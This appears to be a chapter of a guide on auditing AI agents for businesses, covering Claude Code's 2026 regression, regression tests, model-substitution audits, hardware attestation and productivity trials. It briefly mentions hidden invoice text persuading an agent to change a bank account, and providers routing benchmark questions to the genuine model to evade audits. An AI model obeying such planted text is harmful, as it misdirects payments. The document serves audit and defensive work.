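Some customers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, and that it acknowledged strain on its infrastructure at peak hours. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Lower effort both shortens waits and saves computing power, so the published evidence can't settle whether the customers were right.

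### What one customer's logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified as a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, had complained in early April with data. Her analysis on GitHub covered 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. Her collaborator Ben Vanik (2026) also posted the text, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It includes these measures:

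| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's account supports part of this. Lower effort from 4 March could well make an agent read less before it edits, and the memory bug fits the reports of repetition in the last week of the data. The data end on 1 April, before the word limit was introduced, so the limit can't have affected them.

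But most of the fall came before any of the three changes. The agent read 6.3 files per edit in the week of 2 February and 2.8 in the week of 16 February. In Laurenzo's analysis, the typical length of the model's reasoning had also dropped by an estimated 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that on 9 February a new model, Opus 4.6, had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. That could explain the early decline, but Anthropic did not count it as a fault in its April account.

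The analysis put much of the blame on another change, which hid the model's reasoning from users during March. Cherny said the change affected only the display. The analysis also inferred from differences between hours of the day that Anthropic rationed reasoning when demand was high, but nothing in the company's account supports that.

Laurenzo's team had changed its own work as well. In February it ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March it expanded to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third, so the baseline is small, and it may come from different kinds of task. Another measure counts how often a script stopped the agent from giving up early. The script intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the team wrote it in response to those failures, so the earlier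 count may be zero only because nobody was tracking them.

Her logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently, but much weaker evidence of why. To tell a change in the agent from a change in the work, a customer has to give the agent the same work twice.

### Regression tests with a private task set

The wholesaler can also use the invoices with known answers that it already plants as a regression set. The wholesaler should run the whole set when it signs the contract, whenever the vendor gives notice of a change, and on a schedule, since the vendor can't give notice of a bug it doesn't know about. It has to save the first results, because the old version may no longer be available when it needs a comparison.

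A private set also stops a provider from recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending only those to the genuine model, an evasion that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes. The invoices should pass through the product the way the clerks use it. If the agent sometimes waits overnight for an approval, some of the test cases should too, or the wholesaler could miss the kind of bug that affected Claude Code.

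A small set finds only large regressions. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share p₁ of tasks before a change and p₂ after it. If the tester uses different, independent tasks on each side, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real fall of the specified size. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs each before and after the change. With only 200 runs on each side, the wholesaler would have about an 11% chance of detecting that fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 runs on each side.

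Using the same tasks on both sides reduces these numbers, because hard tasks then count equally against both versions. Only tasks whose result changes are informative. If b is the share that went from right to wrong and c the share that went from wrong to right, the number of tasks needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 6% of tasks got worse and 3% got better, the fall is still three points, but the wholesaler needs only about 780 tasks, each run once per version. If 12% got worse and 9% got better, the fall is the same, but the wholesaler needs about 1,800 tasks. Pairing therefore helps most when an agent gives consistent results. It would save more runs with GPT-6 Astra, which tended to complete a given workflow every time or never, than with Kimi-K3, which was less consistent.

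The wholesaler can use fewer invoices if it runs each one several times. Suppose the unchanged agent, run twice on the same set, gets a different result on 8% of invoices. About 700 runs per version are then enough to detect a three-point fall on that set, so 200 invoices run four times each would be sufficient. At $6,000 for 10,000 invoices, those 800 runs would cost $480 if the vendor charges for them, and the clerks have already worked out the answers. The result shows whether the agent changed on those 200 invoices, but an estimate of the change across all invoices would still be uncertain, because the regression may mainly affect layouts that the set includes or leaves out by chance.

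False alarms add up over repeated tests. Lowering the false-alarm rate per test from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more runs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A large company can afford more testing than a volunteer can.

Tracking a system's behaviour can also warn buyers of a change, with less work than grading its answers. Laurenzo's count of files read per edit needed no answer key, and the wholesaler could similarly count how many documents the agent opens before each payment. If the count changes, the vendor's release notes may suggest why. Anthropic (2026) publishes dated notes for Claude Code, for example, but release notes describe what a developer meant to change and may omit unintended effects.

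### Checking which model answers

A regression test measures results, so it cannot tell the wholesaler whether it is getting the model it pays for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, approach that question by comparing answers from a service with answers from a genuine copy of the model. Their most effective test scores two answers to the same prompt by how often they have the same token in the same position, and then calculates

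distance = agreement within the genuine sample + agreement within the service's sample − 2 × agreement between the two samples

If two answers from the same sample agree in 30% of positions on average, but two answers from different samples agree in only 27%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.06. The distance should be close to zero if the models are the same. To check whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart.

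With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released, and some differed as much as a different model's answers would have. A mismatch does not prove substitution, since a provider may have implemented a setting wrongly. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed. He and his colleagues disclosed this and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.

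A provider can make cheating much harder to detect by using a compressed model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the same test did no better than chance when the provider did this for 20% of requests. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell compressed versions from originals. The accuracy lost to compression depends on the model and the task. Llama-3-70B's score on a general knowledge benchmark fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

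*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduces the number of suspicious-looking requests by sending each prompt only once, and it can use ordinary prompts. However, the tester scores each answer with a local copy of the model, so the method, like *API-TAIL*, works only for models that the tester can download. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this scoring typically requires generating about 100 comparison answers per prompt.

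*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the highest rate of apparent substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini more cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The study checked 24 model services from three resellers against known models' patterns of response, or fingerprints, and 11 (45.83%) failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. The rate is weak evidence about established vendors, but a buyer could ask whether its vendor gets the model from the developer or a documented distributor.

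Detecting that a service has changed is easier than identifying the model behind it, because the tester can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Some services return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and looked for shifts in these numbers. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, almost all of which offered openly available models. In controlled tests, the method detected changes somewhat better than repeated benchmark questions did, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $332.

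The researchers could not confirm most of the real-world changes. Of the providers they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The test also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new version of the server software. Only 23% of the services on one large marketplace returned log probabilities on request.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. At the lowest randomness setting, the service still alternates between the two, but even a tiny change to the model usually makes it return the same word every time. The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI recorded one of them in its public change log. On 29 January, the company had begun answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3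 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct.

If the wholesaler sees only queued payments, it can't use any of these methods itself, but its vendor can, and could agree to share the alerts. An alert should trigger a run of the regression set to show whether the change matters for invoices. Neither party should rely on such checks alone. In the Claude Code case, a tester who sent prompts straight to the API would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the harness. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also relays users' complaints that Claude Code delegated tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

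### Proof from the hardware

A provider can offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the provider's staff cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the software and the model's weights and signs it with a key built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the model's developer published. If anyone has swapped or compressed the model, the hashes will differ.

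The protection need not make a system slow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. Purely mathematical proofs are further from practical use for this purpose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed several minutes to prove a single result from a medium-sized model.

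The main obstacle to hardware proof is that a buyer cannot impose it and depends on the provider to offer it. Buyers must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash of it without revealing the weights, which would at least let customers see when the model changed. But the hash would not cover the vendor's instructions, memory handling or matching rules unless the vendor ran those in the sealed environment too, and it would not show how many invoices the agent will get right.

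### Fixed versions and their costs

Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which should keep the wholesaler's test results valid for longer. Choosing one is a sensible default for software that moves money, but it holds only the model constant. The provider can still change the servers, and the vendor can still change the harness. Freezing the whole product would also preserve its faults. A customer who had frozen Claude Code at the end of March would have kept the memory bug after Anthropic fixed it.

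A customer who stays on one version also gives up improvements. When Anthropic reran its automated code review on the change that had caused the bug, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6, given the same files, did not. Security is a more urgent reason to update. If someone discovers that hidden text in an invoice can persuade the agent to change a bank account, the wholesaler needs the corrected version that day. The customer can also keep a version only until the provider retires it. In January, Together AI redirected some customers' requests to a model twice the size of the one they had chosen, whether or not they had tested the new one.

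For ordinary updates, the wholesaler can keep the old version for two weeks while it runs the regression set on the new one. Suppose a good update would reduce wrong payments from 500 to 400 a month, so a two-week delay would cause 50 extra wrong payments. A bad update that lowers accuracy by three points would cause 300 extra wrong payments in the month it might take to notice. If the test reliably catches bad updates, waiting reduces errors overall when more than about one update in seven is that bad. The wholesaler should install a security fix at once and have clerks approve every large payment until the regression results are back.

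## Measuring the effect on employees' work

An update that passes the regression set keeps the agent as accurate as it was, but the wholesaler bought the agent to save its clerks' time. The clerks used to spend five minutes on each invoice. Now they check payments, chase invoices that the agent has put on hold and correct supplier records, some of which is new work. The wholesaler can use timesheets to measure how long this takes, but nobody can observe how many hours the clerks would have worked without the agent. Any claim about time saved therefore depends on how well those hours are estimated.

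### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

The cheapest method is to ask the clerks how much time the agent saves them. To answer, each clerk has to estimate how long the same invoices would take by hand and, like the users in Microsoft's Copilot survey, may mistake easier work for faster work.

A before-and-after comparison uses records instead of impressions. If clerks took 5.0 minutes per invoice in spring and 3.0 in autumn, the agent seems to have cut the time per invoice by 40%, even if some of the reduction came from a new form that suppliers find easier to fill in.

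A comparison group can remove some of that error. Suppose a second office, which uses the new form but has no agent, went from 5.0 minutes to 4.5. The first office would presumably have reached 4.5 as well, so the agent cut its time from 4.5 minutes to 3.0, or by 33%. If no single office is a good match, an analyst can build a synthetic control, a weighted combination of several offices whose past figures closely tracked the first office's. The main bias comes from how the first office got the agent. If its manager volunteered because she was already reorganising the work, the offices' times would have diverged even without the agent.

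Randomly choosing which clerks, offices or invoices get the agent deals with that problem. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and a confidence interval shows how much those differences could affect the result. However, people can refuse to take part, drop out when they are assigned to the group they didn't want, or keep certain work out of the trial. This selection effect has become the main difficulty in trials of AI tools.

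### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The best-known randomised trial of AI at work comes from METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined each task before the flip, using AI could not change how much work counted as one task.

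The developers recorded how long each task took, and the researchers calculated

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

The researchers used the forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) when the developers could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

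The slowdown result is now dated, since it applied to tools from the first half of 2025. It also came from developers who knew their large, demanding projects very well, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The gap of 39 percentage points between felt and measured effects is more relevant to a buyer today, although it comes from only 16 people. Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, told IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not explain the gap. The developers had recorded their own hours, so self-reported data were not the whole problem. They erred when comparing a task they had done with a version of it they had not done. A buyer that has to rely on its staff's reports should therefore ask how long today's work took and make the comparison itself.

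### When employees refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR again randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned readers not to trust them.

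| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but some people cited the update as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this misreading. Even if the estimate were reliable, 18% would be the wrong figure for productivity, because a developer who needs 18% less time per task completes 22% more tasks an hour (1/0.82 = 1.22).

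METR distrusted its data mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join for that reason, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR (2026) thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

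A simple example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. Suppose AI saves half the time on half of a company's tasks and nothing on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 25%. If employees withhold 40% of the tasks on which AI saves time, then out of every 100 tasks the trial receives 30 of that kind and all 50 of the others. The measured saving is

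(30 × 50% + 50 × 0%) / 80 = 18.75%, or about 19%

Randomising the 80 remaining tasks perfectly would not remove the bias, because it arose before the draw. The company could just as easily make the opposite error by measuring only the tasks on which employees chose to use AI. If they chose well, it would find a saving of 50%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the independent blogger TFD looked for signs of this in METR's published data. AI reduced task time by about 6% across all developers. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones with the largest savings, which produced an estimate of 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure, and the times of tasks that never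 entered the trial can't be recovered, so the estimate shows roughly how much selection could matter and is not a corrected result.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold a task, because the researchers had chosen it. The pilot covered only one task, whose success is easy to measure, and it compared two models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But many companies now face a similar comparison, between the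 version they have and a more expensive one.

### Time saved and value added

Some studies use records of work that employees did with AI to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this for 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session, then divided that by the time the employee had spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one employee to 13 times for another.

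METR treats these figures as loose upper limits. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. The sessions also left out the part of the day when staff did not use Claude Code. An employee who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. One employee reviewed eight of his own code submissions and judged that he would have skipped about three and a half of them, which accounted for 47% of the estimated time. A vendor's dashboard has the same faults if it multiplies the number of completed tasks by an assumed number of minutes per task and reports the total as "hours saved".

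The last point is why METR distinguishes speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the project may hardly need the dashboard. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR measured value with three questions, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these were between 1.4 and 2 times.

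METR gave several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own employees, who know about the gap in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look up the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. Respondents' median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was a gain of 1.3 times, but METR had timed developers over a period centered on that month and found them slower. The groups were different, so both results could be right. METR knew of no study besides its own first trial that had compared felt and measured gains for the same people.

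The survey is still useful for comparing groups or years if the bias stays similar. It suggests that a company should ask about value, and ask managers as well as the employees who use the tool.

### Microsoft's study of coding agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two agents that programmers run by typing commands, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All three work at Microsoft, which records what its engineers do, so they could avoid both opinions and refusals. They measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer has submitted for review and a colleague has accepted and added to the product.

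The first analysis used a synthetic control. The researchers selected engineers who had used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 (the adopters) and a sample of engineers who had never used one. They randomly divided the non-users into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. Using data from the previous 461 days, they fitted a statistical model relating the adopters' output to those ten averages, then used it to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged over the next 115 days without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

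People who start using a new tool in its first week are not typical, so the researchers ran a placebo check. They repeated the analysis as if the rollout had begun on 6 October 2025, when nothing had happened, and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This makes it unlikely that the adopters were already pulling far ahead of their colleagues, though a smaller trend is possible. The check cannot rule out the effect of something that began in January, such as a large product launch that kept the adopters unusually busy.

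A second analysis compared each engineer's own weeks, so lasting differences between adopters and others could not affect the result. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five days or more. The researchers treat this as an association, because heavier use may coincide with easier work. Time off could also produce this pattern. For example, an engineer might use the agent every day she works and merge one pull request a day, the same rate as before she had it. She would have five days of use and five pull requests in a full week, and three of each in a week with two days of leave. Her output would be 67% higher in the week of heavier use, even though the agent had no effect on it.

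Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the two products among engineers who used only one. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't, and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more. Microsoft sells Copilot CLI through its subsidiary GitHub, but buys Claude Code. Shortly after the period studied, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft and that this may have shaped their study. They suggest that the difference may arise because engineers used the tools for different kinds of work, or because Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's systems better. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so this evidence is not enough for a buyer to choose between them.

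Pull requests are a convenient measure but easy to inflate. An engineer who splits one change into three triples her count, and an agent may encourage that by making small changes easy. The count also leaves out faults that surface months later and code that is harder to maintain. METR avoided the splitting problem by defining each task before randomly assigning it, but this meant a much smaller trial. At Microsoft, if pull requests stayed the same size and engineers worked the same hours, 24% more pull requests would mean 19% less time on each. All the engineers had also had older versions of Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24% estimates what command-line agents added at a company that already used AI. A company starting without AI might see a different gain.

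### Quality as well as speed

A trial that measures only time would count an employee who works faster but worse as a success. Much office work has no equivalent of the tests programmers can run on their code, so this drop in quality may go unnoticed. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, therefore had experts grade the work in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. The wording of a patent's claims determines what the patent protects, so a fluent draft can be worth very little if its claims are badly worded.

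*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI writing tool that Google was developing, and the other 43 worked without generative AI. After about 10 days and again after about 90, each lawyer drafted part of a patent for a fictional product within a time limit. Finally, they all corrected a flawed draft without AI. Two lawyers from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used the tool. They scored it from 1 to 5 on whether the patent would stand up in court, technical accuracy, breadth of wording, completeness and clarity.

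*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that lawyers with AI wrote better drafts than those without it, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first round and 0.38 in the second. A gain of 0.34 would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers who worked without AI. On a task done without AI, lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had used the tool for three months did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong results and more weak ones among them.

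The result for junior lawyers may be unreliable because it rests on only 24 people, seven of them in the group without AI. About a third of the lawyers left before the last task (33% of those without AI and 31% of those with it). The similar rates make a large bias less likely but don't exclude one. The graders' marks for the same piece of work agreed only moderately, with a correlation between 0.47 and 0.59. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and the firms all did patent work for Google. Blind grading limits how far these ties could have influenced the scores.

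The evidence on speed was always going to be weaker, because the researchers planned to rely on the lawyers' own reports of how long they spent and their impressions of how much time they had gained or lost (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the trial's registration). The tool also dated from 2025. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests now often prefer patents drafted by AI (Law360, *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*).

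*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which AI raised performance on some tasks and lowered it on others of the same kind that seemed about as difficult. An average across both sets of tasks would have been of little use to the firm, which could gain more by learning which tasks to use AI for.

Government trials of office assistants show the same unevenness, and their results depend on the method used. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same months, the Department for Business and Trade also watched some staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed spreadsheet data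 more slowly and less accurately. The department observed too few people for precise estimates, and it found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. A finance team that works mainly in spreadsheets could not have relied on the 26-minute average.

### A trial that a mid-sized company can run

The wholesaler has about six clerks, too few to divide into two groups, since one fast clerk could decide the result. It can randomise invoices instead. For a month, the accounts software sends each of 4,000 incoming invoices at random either to the agent, with a clerk checking its work, or to a clerk who processes it by hand. This resembles METR's design, with the advantage that the clerks do not choose which invoices enter the trial. If the time per invoice averages 5 minutes and has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard error of the difference between the two sets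 of 2,000 is

√(5²/2,000 + 5²/2,000) ≈ 0.16 minutes

The trial then has an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 0.44 minutes (2.8 × 0.16), or 9%. The wholesaler has to add the time that clerks later spend on corrections and calls from suppliers to the total for the invoice that caused them. One weakness is that clerks who switch between two ways of working all day may be slower at both.

A larger company can introduce the agent team by team, in random order. Take the vendor's other customer, which makes 20,000 payments a week, and suppose it has 48 clerks in 12 teams. Every four weeks, a draw picks three more teams:

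| Weeks | Teams with the agent | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 to 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 to 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 17 to 20 | 12 | 0 |

Everyone gets the agent within 17 weeks, so clerks have little reason to refuse, and the vendor can train three teams at a time. The company then compares each team's minutes per invoice before and after the team got the agent, and subtracts changes that affected all teams in the same weeks, such as the year-end rush. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used staggered adoption similarly to study the software output of 718 companies, but those companies had picked their own dates. Drawing the dates by lot removes the suspicion that the teams with the agent were ready to improve anyway. If a busy team postpones its start, the analysis should still use the date from the draw, because teams could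 bring that bias back by choosing a quiet month.

The smallest saving this schedule can reliably detect depends on how much a team's four-week average time fluctuates for reasons specific to that team. If that fluctuation has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from one period to the next, the standard error of the estimated saving is σ/√4.5. The 4.5 is the amount of variation in which teams have the agent that remains after the analysis adjusts for differences between teams and between periods. If σ is 8% of the average time, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, and the company has an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 11%. If σ is 5%, it has the same chance of detecting a saving of about 7%. The company can estimate σ from last year's records before deciding whether the trial is worth running.

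The company should measure errors in the same trial, using reviewers who do not know which payments the agent prepared. It needs to review about 1,500 payments prepared with the agent and 1,500 prepared without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%. It needs more if errors cluster in particular teams. The company already reviews 500 payments a week, so the extra work is mostly recording which team each payment came from.

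The agent's price determines how precise the measurement has to be. At $30 an hour, five minutes of a clerk's time cost $2.50. If the agent costs $0.60 per invoice, as it does for the wholesaler, it has to save 24% of that time to pay for itself. With a standard error of 3.8 points, a measured saving of 35% has a 95% interval from about 28% to 42%, so the agent is worth its price if the company can use the hours saved. A measured saving of 27% has an interval from 20% to 34%. The company would know that the agent saves time, but not whether it saves enough, and could reasonably ask the vendor for a lower price.

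## From faster tasks to company results

Suppose the wholesaler's one-month trial finds that the agent saves 35% of the time clerks spend on invoices. At five minutes each, 10,000 invoices used to take 833 hours a month, so the agent saves 292 hours. The monthly check of 200 payments takes 17 hours, which leaves 275. At $30 an hour, those hours are worth $8,250, and the agent costs $6,000 a month. The finance director could report a monthly gain of $2,250, but the wholesaler still employs the same six clerks. If they do nothing useful with the 275 hours, the company is $6,000 a month worse off. To break even, it needs them to spend 200 of those hours on work worth $30 an hour.

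### Where the saved time goes

The wholesaler can turn saved hours into money by paying for fewer hours, for example by cutting overtime or leaving a vacancy unfilled. But the saving is spread across six clerks, at about two hours a day each. If all six have to be there when suppliers telephone, the company can't do without any of them.

The company could instead have the clerks earn the early-payment discounts some suppliers offer. But if the finance director approves all payments on Friday afternoon, an invoice the agent processes on Monday still waits until Friday. The approval is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process no matter how fast the other steps become.

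Rework in another department can use up part of the saving. When the agent pays the wrong supplier, someone in purchasing may spend an hour sorting it out, and that hour never appears on the clerks' timesheets. Clerks may also spend the time they save on other work, such as reconciling supplier accounts every month instead of every quarter, which may be worth doing but doesn't process any more invoices. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams, suggests that programmers put saved time into extra testing and more thorough reviews. It also says that many companies cautiously use AI for low-risk work such as old bugs, where even a large gain in speed earns little.

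Low use is a simpler explanation. If a tool saves one employee in ten 30% of their time and the others don't use it, the company saves 3% of its employees' total time.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Software companies offer the best evidence on bottlenecks because their systems record every stage of the work. Chen and Stratton obtained about 300 million of these records from Jellyfish, covering 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They use a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare companies that had adopted AI coding tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison is valid only if all of these companies would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with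 growth. A company that rushed approval because it was about to launch a product would be an exception.

Assistants that suggest code as a programmer types had small effects. Companies using them produced 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits (saved sets of changes) and 5% more pull requests, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

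Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in the project-tracking software Jira, along with completed projects and features. An issue is an item of work that a team marks as resolved once the code is in the live product. Both measures rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but not significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%, though not a smaller gain or none at all. To check whether companies were resolving larger issues rather than more of them, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

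Companies also did not clearly produce the same output with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but engineering jobs could have fallen by up to 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton attribute much of the lost gain to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose coding takes 40% of the labour in a feature, review takes 20%, and design, meetings and release take the rest. If coding becomes 1.3 times as productive, the labour per feature falls to

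0.40/1.3 + 0.60 ≈ 0.908

of what it was, and output per worker rises by about 10% (1/0.908 ≈ 1.10). If review then takes a quarter longer, its share grows from 0.20 to 0.25 of the original labour. The total is 0.958, and the gain shrinks to about 4%.

Both results are below Chen and Stratton's limit of 12%. The 40% share for coding may be too high, since *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work. If coding were 30% of the work, the two gains would be 7% and 2%, and an agent that wrote all the code instantly would raise output per worker by only 43%.

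The calculation assumes that engineers can move from coding to reviewing as needed. If only a few senior engineers can approve changes and they are already fully booked, reviews that take a quarter longer will cut the company's output by 20%, no matter how much code their colleagues write. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had become her team's bottlenecks, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

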